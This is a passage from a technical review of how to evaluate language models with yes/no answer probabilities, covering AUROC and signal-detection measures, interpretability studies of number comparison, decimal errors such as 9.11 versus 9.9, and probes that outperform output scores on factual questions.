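which gives 0.146 for 7 and 5 and −0.014 for 1923 and 1987. Accuracy was high in the outer bins and fell sharply near zero. Sasaki and colleagues were testing quantities with units, however, and traced many of the errors to cases where the larger number had the smaller unit, as in 110 cm and 1.2 m. Bare integers don't create that conflict, so the drop may well be smaller for them.

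### What to report

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that guesses. Suppose a test has 500 true and 500 false items, and the model's yes-score is above 0.5 on every one. It gets only the true items right, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that guessed at random would also score about 50%, but with about 250 correct answers on each side. If 700 of the 1,000 items were true, the model that always answers yes would score 70%, which could be mistaken for partial ability. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false items shows the difference, because the model that always answers yes scores 100% on true items and 0% on false ones, while the guessing model scores about 50% on both.

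Mahendra and colleagues found a nearly pure case of this. One of their tests had 976 statements, half of them true. One true statement was that Willy, who has 1,400 crayons, has more than Lucy, who has 290. InternLM2-Math-plus-7B, a model trained for mathematics, was right on 50.2% of the statements. It judged 95.9% of the true statements correctly but only 4.5% of the false ones.

Accuracy broken down by true answer depends on the cut-off, so the evaluator should also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher yes-score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose four true items have yes-scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.82, and four false items have 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model answers yes to all eight, so its accuracy is 50%. But the true item scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about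 0.94. The model separates true from false well, but the cut-off is badly placed. If the model gave every item a yes-score of 0.90, its accuracy would still be 50%, but its AUROC would be 0.5, since ties count as half.

*TrialJev* (2026), which matches patients to clinical trials, shows the same thing with real data. One classifier, based on the logits of answer letters from Qwen3.8-27B, recognized 71.2% of eligible pairs and 87.4% of excluded ones. Another way of reading the same model recognized 81.1% and 82.8%, and was 3.6 percentage points more accurate overall. Their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.008, so most of the accuracy gap came from the first classifier's decision threshold.

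Because every inequality has a swapped partner, the evaluator can also count the pairs in which the true version gets the higher yes-score. This count is stricter than the AUROC in one respect, because it compares questions about the same two numbers. Partners are not independent, so an error estimate should resample whole pairs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, took this precaution in a study of whether models can recognize AI-written text, treating each human text and its AI versions as one unit.

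Psychologists describe the same distinction with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone tells two cases apart) from the criterion (how readily they answer yes). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies its standard formulas to language models:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

Here H is the share of true items answered yes, F is the share of false items answered yes, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A negative c means the model leans toward yes. For InternLM2-Math-plus-7B, H is 0.959 and F is about 0.955, so d′ is only 0.04 and c is −1.72. The model could barely tell true statements from false ones and had a very strong tendency to answer yes. The formulas need adjustment when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite.

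A preference for one word can move the criterion, but as Laubrock points out, it can't put the items in the wrong order. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 therefore needs another explanation. Evidence for one answer may be raising the model's score for the other, as Laubrock found for some judgments of AI authorship. With simple inequalities, a sensible first check is whether the labels are swapped in the code.

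The last figure to report is the answer mass for each bin. If it is 0.98 for numbers written in digits and 0.05 for numbers written in words, a lower accuracy on words may only mean that the model would have replied in a different format.

### Six models on four-digit numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 random inequality prompts of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of two answer tokens, "Yes" and "No", each with a leading space. They counted a model as correct if the right answer had the higher logit. This is the same as a yes-score with one token on each side and a cut-off of 0.5.

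The table lists their accuracies and the two attention heads that most influenced the answer in a later experiment. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer of a model has many.

| Model | Accuracy | Layers | Most influential head (effect) | Second (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 28 | layer 17, head 1 (0.32) | layer 17, head 11 (0.28) |
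| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 36 | layer 24, head 5 (0.37) | layer 24, head 7 (0.20) |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 36 | layer 22, head 5 (0.33) | layer 23, head 0 (0.17) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 28 | layer 18, head 15 (0.22) | layer 20, head 1 (0.13) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | 32 | layer 15, head 4 (0.23) | layer 13, head 21 (0.09) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 99.8% | 42 | layer 25, head 8 (0.08) | layer 38, head 14 (0.07) |

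Llama made 19 errors in 1,000 questions, and the other models made two or three each. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for true and false items, but with so few errors, any bias toward answering true or false must be small. If half the items were true and all 19 of Llama's errors were on items of one kind, it would still have been right on about 96% of that kind.

We can't infer from these accuracies how common such success is, because Bhardia and colleagues selected models that scored at least 98% so that they could study how models perform the comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides some independent support. Yuchi and colleagues chose widely used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, plus two versions of GPT-4.1, and mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. That result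 seems to concern written answers, and the footnote doesn't give the number of questions.

The prompts were also easier than the example suggests. If the numbers were drawn evenly from 1,000 to 9,999, comparing only the first two digits would give about 99.4% accuracy. Llama scored slightly below this, and the other five models scored too close to it for 1,000 questions to show a difference. The results show that the two logits usually favor the right answer on random four-digit pairs, but they are weak evidence that the models use all four digits. Every prompt used ">", so a model that ignored the sign could also have done well.

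### How the models compare two numbers

Bhardia and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind the answers, meaning a small set of components that together perform the comparison. Their main tool was activation patching. They ran a model on a true inequality and on its swapped, false version. Then they ran the false version again, but replaced the output of one component with its output from the true version. If u is the logit of the answer token, the effect of the component is

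effect = (u(patched) − u(false)) / (u(true) − u(false)).

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the logit from the true version.

In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the activations at the first digit of either number measurably changed the answer's logit, as expected, because that digit usually decides the comparison. At the end of the prompt, heads 5 and 7 of layer 24 had the largest effects, 0.37 and 0.20, while the next head had an effect of 0.07. The same two heads had the largest effects for two-digit and eight-digit numbers. Their outputs formed separate groups for true and false prompts when plotted along their main directions of variation. Adding more or less of the main direction during a run moved the log-odds up or down roughly in proportion and often reversed the answer.

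They also found that head 12 of layer 20 fed both of these heads. Head 5 was the main contributor to a neuron in layer 30 that raised "Yes", and head 7 to a neuron in layer 31 that raised "No". The other Qwen models had a similar arrangement, with one or two important heads in a middle or late layer, though in Qwen3-4B a single head performed both functions.

Llama and Gemma appeared to work differently. True and false prompts were already separate from layer 13 in Llama and partly separate from layer 18 in Gemma, in both cases before the layer with the most influential head. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these models spread the comparison over many components, and that the heads the study had found only passed on or strengthened an existing signal.

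The contrast between families is less clear than this suggests. Gemma's top two heads have similar effects, 0.08 and 0.07, but Llama's first head has more than twice the effect of its second, a wider lead than in Qwen2.5-7B. The main evidence that Llama is different is therefore the plots of where true and false prompts separate. Those plots show only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so a model could already have computed the answer along another direction.

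A closer study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that this may be what happens. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had the model complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 4 is". They used 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. One head in layer 14 copied information about the first number to the position of the second. Neurons in layer 14 then compared the two within limited ranges of values, and neurons in layer 15 combined these partial results into a signal for which number was larger. Twelve neurons did most of the comparing.

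All this happened before layer 18, where Bhardia and colleagues found the most influential head in Qwen2.5-7B. If the model handles yes/no questions in the same way, that head may be copying the result of the comparison from the position of the second number instead of computing it. The prompts were different, so this is only a plausible way to fit the two findings together.

The earlier paper *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used a task without the words "yes" and "no". GPT-2 small completed sentences about, for example, a war that began in 1732. Each sentence stopped after the first two digits of the end year, here 17. The total probability of two-digit endings above 32, minus the total for all other endings, averaged 81.7 percentage points over 10,000 sentences. Attention heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, and neurons in the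 last four layers raised the probability of later years. When only this circuit of heads and neurons received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

Completing a year tests comparison less directly, because a general tendency to predict large numbers also helps. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, found signs of this tendency in GPT-2. One internal feature it identified favored end years above about 60 even when the start year was 90. Goodfire selected its features using a single sentence about a war that began in 1711, so other features may depend more on the start year. Yes/no questions about swapped pairs avoid the problem, because a preference for large numbers doesn't help the model choose between "Yes" and "No".

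The year task also gives some evidence that equally accurate models work differently inside. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), three models with about a billion active parameters each completed the year correctly 99.6% of the time, but the heads that attended most strongly to the start year were in different places in each model. Attention alone doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so these heads may not be the ones that produce it. But if models do reach the same accuracy in different ways, they may also fail on different inputs, and one model's good result on four-digit integers is a poor guide to how another model will do on a different kind of number.

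## Where number comparisons go wrong

The best-known numerical mistake of language models is calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. People often describe such mistakes as trouble with small numbers, which can mean three things. The numbers may be small integers, like 7 and 5. They may be below one, or differ only after the decimal point, like 9.11 and 9.9. Or they may be close together, whatever their size, like 4,731 and 4,738. A model that does well on random four-digit integers could still fail at any of these.

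Models have done worst at comparing decimals, and there is little sign that small integers are hard for them. Most of the evidence comes from written answers, and much of it from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### One- and two-digit integers

Small integers are the easiest case to test, since anyone with an open-weight model could score every pair of one-digit numbers within minutes, but they have the least direct evidence. Bhardia and colleagues measured accuracy only on four-digit numbers, though they also used 100 swapped pairs of two-digit numbers to look for the attention heads behind the answer in Qwen2.5-3B. The two most influential heads had effects of 0.27 and 0.14 on two-digit pairs, compared with 0.37 and 0.20 on four-digit pairs and 0.47 and 0.29 on eight-digit pairs. Other components may contribute more when the numbers are short, so the smaller effects don't show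 that the model is less accurate on two-digit numbers.

The closest thing to an accuracy test comes from Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They had Llama 3 8B complete prompts such as "between 121 or 171, the larger number is:" for pairs of integers from 0 to 999 that differ in a single digit. The model was right on 94% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 97% in the tens digit, and 92% in the hundreds digit. Overall, it made 755 errors on 13,392 pairs (5.6%). The model wrote out its answers, but Llama 3 has a single token for every integer up to 999, so the test comes close to comparing two next-token probabilities.

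Some of these errors may come from a preference for the first or second number, regardless of their values. Levy and Geva seem to have asked about each pair in only one order, and if so, such a preference would affect their results. Their total for each digit is just below 4,500, the number of pairs that differ only in that digit, ignoring order. They also don't give separate figures for numbers below 100.

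Larger models of the same period had little trouble. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write out the larger or smaller of two numbers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 chose the larger of two short integers with high accuracy.

### Decimals in Gemma-2-2B

The clearest failure in a direct comparison of "Yes" and "No" comes from Singhvi's (2025) blog post *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, which tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, with questions of the form "Is {a} > {b}?" Singhvi blocked every token except "Yes" and "No", so the model's answer was whichever had the higher logit, as in the four-digit test by Bhardia and colleagues. He wrote 500 questions of each kind. In the decimal questions, the two numbers differed only after the decimal point.

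| Kind of pair | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, equal length | 99% of 233 | 74% of 267 | 85.7% |
| Integers, different lengths | 99% of 245 | 71% of 255 | 84.7% |
| Decimals, equal length | 100% of 236 | 5% of 264 | 49.8% |
| Decimals, different lengths | 100% of 254 | 15% of 246 | 58.2% |
| Text strings, equal length | 27% of 252 | 76% of 248 | 51.3% |
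| Text strings, different lengths | 13% of 268 | 85% of 232 | 46.4% |

The last column weights the two accuracies by the number of questions. For equal-length decimals, this gives

(1.00 × 236 + 0.05 × 264) / 500 ≈ 49.8%.

That is chance accuracy, but the answers were not random, since the model answered yes to about 97% of these questions. It was also biased toward yes on equal-length integers, though much less. Its signal-detection sensitivity d′ there was about 3.0 and its criterion c was about −0.8, so it separated true from false well but answered yes too often.

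For decimals, these accuracies don't measure how well the model separates true from false. All the true items scored above the cut-off, but so did 95% of the false ones. The AUROC could be anywhere from 0.05, if those false items all scored above the true ones, to 1, if they all scored below. The post doesn't report an AUROC, but it does examine the model's internals.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. At each layer, Singhvi measured how far the activations pointed toward "Yes" rather than "No", using the weights that the model applies after its last layer. The sign of the result shows which word would be more probable if the model stopped at that layer. Accuracy stayed near chance through most of the network, peaked at 80–90% around layer 23, and then fell, returning almost to chance for decimals at layer 25. The bias toward "Yes" was slight in layers 3 to 14, rose steeply in layers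 15 to 19, disappeared by layer 23, and returned in the last two layers.

He concluded that the model represents the right answer internally and that the last layer corrupts it. A simpler possibility is that the last layer shifted the answers without losing any information. Each layer's accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off of zero, so if the last two layers raised "Yes" by the same amount on every question, accuracy would fall even though true questions still scored higher than false ones. His plots of the last layer's activations support this explanation, because true and false numerical questions still form separate groups.

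His next experiments changed the last layer. Each layer contains a feedforward block, a large set of neurons that adds to the activations. When he replaced the output of the last block with that of the block before it, accuracy rose. He then ranked the 9,216 neurons in the last block by their effect on the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The contribution of neuron j is approximately

c(j) = h(j) × (w(j) · g),

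where h(j) is how strongly the neuron fires, w(j) is the vector it adds to the activations, and g is the gradient of the gap with respect to those activations. A positive contribution helps when the answer is yes and harms when it is no. Switching off the 50 most harmful neurons improved accuracy, most of all on equal-length integers and different-length decimals. Switching off about ten gave a smaller gain. The results were similar when he chose the neurons on one part of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest.

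Nearly all the errors on numerical questions were "Yes" answers to false items, so the most harmful neurons on those questions must mostly push toward "Yes". Removing them may have no more effect than moving the cut-off would. Testing both methods on the same questions would settle this. Moving the cut-off also requires no access to the model's neurons.

Singhvi says the project took about 15 hours of research. It tested one 2-billion-parameter model with one prompt wording, always using ">". Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, made almost no errors on four-digit integers with a nearly identical prompt, so at least his integer results may not carry over to larger models. Blocking the other tokens also hid the answer mass. The post is good evidence that yes-scores can fail badly on decimals at a cut-off of 0.5, but not that they generally do.

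These results don't show how models handle numbers below one, such as 0.3 and 0.25. The post doesn't separate them from other decimals, and a model could treat a leading zero differently from a leading 9.

### 9.11 against 9.9

Reports of this mistake mostly concern written answers. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared 9.11 with 9.8, wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, and answered 9.11. The paper uses this single example to illustrate a method for training models to use tools, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

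Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model wrote its answers at temperature zero. It was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format, 95% of the time in its chat format, and never in a plainer format. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, but greedy decoding should give the same text every time, so the three figures are closer to three observations than to 3,000. In the main text, the model fails when the prompt uses the labels "Q:" and "A:", but the appendix shows a prompt with those labels as the one that works. The study suggests that the format can reverse the answer, but this contradiction makes it a poor guide to which format to use.

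Sandoval found evidence that the format matters by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a run with a working format into a run with a failing one. The model then answered correctly, and copying in the other direction produced the error. The same method did not correct the comparison of 10.9 and 10.11.

That pair was one of five Sandoval tried. The model also failed on 9.8 and 9.11 in the question-and-answer format, but was right in both formats about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. So even the model Sandoval picked for its severe errors got most of these decimal pairs right. A second table gives other models' error rates on the original question, including 20% for the base version of Mistral-7B, 60% for Llama-3.1-70B, and 80% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The Gemma model's error rate fell to 5% after instruction tuning. These figures deserve little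 weight because Sandoval ran each model ten times, and ten runs can't produce an error rate of 5%.

When a model is asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is greater, the probabilities for the first token of its reply don't distinguish the two answers, because both begin with the token "9". Sandoval treated a rise in the probability of "9" as the model committing to the right answer, but it could also have been the start of the wrong one. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking "Is 9.11 greater than 9.8?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or by supplying "9." as the start of the reply and comparing those of "8" and "11".

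### Numbers that are close together

Llama 3 8B had an error rate of 6% on pairs of integers that differed in the units digit, where the gap is at most 9, 3% where the gap was 10 to 90, and 8% where it was 100 to 900. If closeness made integers hard to compare, the model should have made most of its mistakes on the pairs with the smallest gaps. Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the digits, although the highest rate is more than twice the lowest.

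Sasaki and colleagues found that language models' accuracy at comparing quantities with units fell sharply when the two quantities were close. To see what the models' probabilities depended on, they calculated the difference in average log-probability per token between the two possible answers, such as "110 cm" and "1.2 m", and used simple linear models to predict it. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the true gap between the quantities explained 69% of the variation in this difference across all questions, but only 2% when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. On these close questions, two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variation.

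The probabilities therefore followed the cues when the cues disagreed with the quantities. Such disagreement can't occur with bare integers. Neither study covers four-digit integers that share their first two or three digits, so we don't know how small gaps affect comparisons between the numbers on which models otherwise do best.

### Mixed notation

Accuracy falls much further when the two numbers are in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and checked the number that each model wrote. They used 1,600 test questions with numbers of two to nine digits and gave one worked example in the prompt. For each open model, they also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicted which number was larger from the model's internal activations at the end of the question.

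| Model | Written accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notations, most of the smaller models scored close to chance, while the probes were right at least 93% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about numbers than their answers reflect.

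Comparing the two columns unfairly favours the probes, because each probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the model was given only one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the same 8,000 questions, the average accuracy of their written answers rose from 57% to 92%. It reached 95% when they also trained the models to make the probe more accurate. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the models had not been trained on the task.

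Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had written scores of 50% because they almost always gave the second number, so these scores barely measure their knowledge of numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched to always choosing the first, because it was copying the position of the example's answer. Giving both models up to five examples, with the correct answer alternating between first and second place, removed this bias. The swap hardly affected GPT-4.1.

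The models did worse when the numbers were close. Even with several examples, the smaller models were near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, and the two GPT-4.1 models were right 75–85% of the time. The test included only positive exponents, so it had no numbers below one in scientific notation.

These results all come from written answers, and yes-scores on the same pairs could be higher or lower. A yes/no question removes a possible source of error, because the model doesn't have to copy out a long number. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models often gave an answer of the wrong length on the longest decimals, which had dozens of digits. Such an answer counts as wrong even if the model picked the right number. But a model's preference for "Yes" can skew its answers to yes/no questions.

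Probes have also beaten prompting on a wider set of questions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested LLaMA-2 models on true and false statements, including statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. It found that prompting with examples and a bias correction was a "surprisingly weak baseline" compared with its probes.

### Current models

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports the most recent results, for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. All three developers have since released newer models. Ni measured the greatest number of digits at which each model still gave the exact answer at least 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 met this threshold on much longer decimals than the other two, and GPT-5.4 did well on integers. These results also come from written answers. Ni mentions wrongly comparing 9.11 and 9.9 as a typical mistake of leading models, but gives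 no results for that pair.

Across all of Ni's numerical tasks, having Gemini 3 reason a lot rather than a little raised its accuracy on the longer numbers from 63% to 85%, but lowered it on the shorter ones from 93% to 86%. The extra reasoning took about 21 times as many tokens. On the longer numbers, accuracy rose by about 29 percentage points for tasks such as arithmetic, but only 9 for a group of tasks that included comparison. Reasoning may therefore help less with comparison, though the group also included rounding, counting digits and changing formats.

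We don't know how well today's strongest models would score on short decimals if their probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were compared directly. Outsiders can't run this test on the models that don't return log-probabilities.

### Which explanations have support

The most careful experiments support the idea that models store numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva trained probes to read a number's digits from a model's activations, placing each digit t on a circle at the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)). For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes that tried to read the whole value at once, by placing all 2,000 numbers on a single circle, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama uses a single token for each number up to 999, which doesn't separate the digits, so the model must have learned to separate them in training.

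They also tested whether Llama uses these digits. While it completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped one digit's position on the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The output changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit based on the number's overall size worked less than 1% of the time. The digits therefore affect the output, but the model probably holds numbers in other forms too. Yuchi and colleagues could read a number's size from Mistral-7B with a median error of 2.3%, which is good enough to compare 300 with 500 but not 570 with 580.

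Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and didn't extend their findings about digits to mistakes with decimals. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 digit by digit gives the right answer as long as the digits are lined up at the decimal point. To get the comparison wrong this way, the model would have to line them up incorrectly, for instance by treating the 11 and the 9 after the decimal point as whole numbers.

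In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and the sections of a long document follow the same order. The version-number explanation proposes that a model that has read many such numbers might apply this order to decimals. Ni gives a related account based on tokens, in which the model splits the numbers at the point and then compares "11" with "9". Ni supports this by noting that models with different tokenizers have different weaknesses, but these models also differ in size, training and much else.

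The available results count against both accounts as general rules. In all five of Sandoval's pairs, the number with more decimal places is smaller, and reading the decimals as whole numbers would give the wrong answer every time. Llama was right on three of the five. Both pairs it got wrong contain a number ending in ".11", so certain familiar numbers may cause the errors, but two pairs are too few to tell. In Singhvi's test, Gemma did worst on decimals of equal length, such as 9.11 and 9.80, where reading the digits as whole numbers gives the right answer.

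A better test would be to ask the model about 9.9 and 9.11 in both orders, and then about 9.90 and 9.11. Adding the zero should sharply change the log-odds if the model reads the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, but should make little difference if it is merely biased toward "Yes". Telling the model that the numbers are prices, or software versions, would also help separate the two explanations.

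Some indirect evidence suggests that the model uses a length shortcut, taking the longer number as the larger. Singhvi subtracted the average activations on false questions from the average on true ones, and compared the resulting directions across kinds of number. Most had a cosine similarity above 0.85, but the direction for integers of different lengths had a similarity of only about 0.6 to the others, so Gemma may handle those pairs differently. If it did use length, this didn't improve its accuracy, which was slightly lower on those pairs than on integers of equal length. On Sandoval's five decimal pairs, a length shortcut makes the same wrong predictions as the version-number account.

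Small numbers also appear in text as dates, list numbers, scores and chapter headings, which might weaken their link to size. There is evidence that number frequencies affect what models write. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gave six open models tasks whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models tended to overproduce small digits, which are also more common in training text. But the tasks involved writing digits, not comparing numbers. Frequency could just as well make small numbers easier to compare, since they also appear more often in comparisons and sums. Levy and Geva also report that Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, although there are around 10¹⁴ such problems and it can have seen very few of them.

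Response bias has the most direct support. Gemma answered "Yes" to almost all decimal questions, and Llama-2's choice between two numbers followed the position of the answer in the example. With the same prompt, Gemma leaned toward "Yes" for numbers and "No" for text strings, and it leaned toward "Yes" much more strongly for decimals than for integers. A cut-off that suits integers could therefore misclassify most false decimal items.

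## Simple facts that the score gets wrong

Next-token probabilities also give wrong answers to questions that have nothing to do with numbers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Is Sting a police officer?" A language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so the yes-score is about 0.78. Sting is a singer who became famous in a band called the Police. A probe trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal activations gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being right.

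The answer mass is 0.90, so a badly chosen position or a missing spelling can't explain the mistake. Either the model lacks the fact, or it has information about Sting that doesn't affect the probabilities of the answer tokens. Most attempts to tell these two cases apart compare the score with a probe.

### Scores and probes on three sets of questions

Liu and colleagues made the comparison with two base models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They tested the models on yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). For BoolQ and CREAK they compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", and for SciQ the probabilities of the two answers. The prompts contained no worked examples.

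For each set they also trained a linear probe on question-answer pairs labeled right or wrong. To answer a new question, they ran the probe on the question paired with each possible answer and divided each result by the total. The last column of the table gives a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities for the four cases in which it beat the probe.

| Questions | Model | Score | Probe | Weighted average |
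|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the score every time, but the BoolQ results are weak evidence of what the models know. The right answer to about 62% of BoolQ questions is yes, so a model that always favoured "true" would do as well as either model did, and the probes were barely better. On CREAK, where about half the claims are true, the scores were no better than guessing, though a badly placed cut-off may be the cause, as with Gemma's decimals.

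To see how the two methods disagreed, Liu and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability that each method gave to the right answer: below one third, in the middle, or above two thirds. They describe three kinds of disagreement:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. The probe may then come out slightly ahead just because it is less overconfident.
- In what they call "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, as with Sting. They took the word from earlier papers and explicitly do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
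- In heterogeneity, one method is confidently right where the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions.

In most disagreements between the score and the probe, at least one method gave a low-confidence answer. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the score was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. CREAK had many "deception" cases, but also many in which the probe was wrong instead. The Sting example therefore shows a fairly unusual kind of error.

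For GPT-J on SciQ, a weighted average of the probe's output and the score was almost two points more accurate than the probe alone. So the score reflects some information that a linear probe misses.

As in the tests of mixed notation, only the probes were trained on labelled questions. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, the trained model's scores did better than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but worse by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used one prompt wording per dataset and thought better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

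### Cities, translations and negated facts

Many CREAK claims are hard enough that a small model might not know the answer. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark wrote statements so simple that their LLaMA models very probably knew the facts. Some place a city in a country ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine") and some translate a Spanish word ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false). Others negate such statements with "not". Two more sets, of 1,980 statements each, compare numbers written as words. One set uses "larger than", as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller than". The numbers range from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten.

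For their prompting baseline, Marks and Tegmark gave the model five statements from the same set, each followed by TRUE or FALSE, and then a new statement. They compared the probabilities of the two words after correcting for bias. They chose five examples after trying different numbers on the city statements. Because the probes did well against this baseline, Marks and Tegmark concluded that features other than truth were influencing the model's output.

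In one of their experiments, the average probabilities were far from certain even for statements as simple as "'gato' means 'cat'". They gave LLaMA-13B a prompt with five labelled Spanish translations and read its probabilities for the label of a sixth. On average, the probability of TRUE was 0.55 higher than that of FALSE when the sixth translation was correct, and 0.45 lower when it was wrong. If the two words shared nearly all the probability, the average yes-scores were about 0.78 and 0.28. These averages fall on the right sides of 0.5, but they don't give the accuracy, and a model with high confidence in the right answers would have averages much closer to 1 and 0.

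Negation causes a worse problem for anyone who scores whole statements instead of answer words. Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, because Paris and France often occur together. An evaluator who took the more probable of "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Poland" as the model's answer would usually pick the false one.

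The score makes a similar error with statements about numbers. LLaMA-13B assigned a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", perhaps because people tend to compare numbers that are close together. Yes/no and true/false questions avoid this problem because the statement is in the prompt and only the answer word gets a score.

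They may not avoid it completely, because association can also affect the activations from which the model computes its answer. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along the directions in which they varied most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated in one direction, and "smaller than" statements separated in the opposite direction. This would be expected if the most prominent feature is whether the first number is larger, regardless of what the statement claims. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction, as expected if the feature is truth. Smaller models may therefore be more likely to ignore the relation, though such plots are only indirect evidence.

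### Reworded and unfamiliar statements

A model may get a fact right in its usual wording but wrong when it is reworded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest dataset contains true and false statements on topics such as cities and animals. For the other three, they turned the multiple-choice tests MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA into statements by joining each question to one of its answers.

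They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, by machine-translating them into French and Spanish, or by putting the words in an odd order, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They also negated statements, which reverses the right answer. To measure how unfamiliar a statement had become, they used its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)),

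where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model found the tokens about as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

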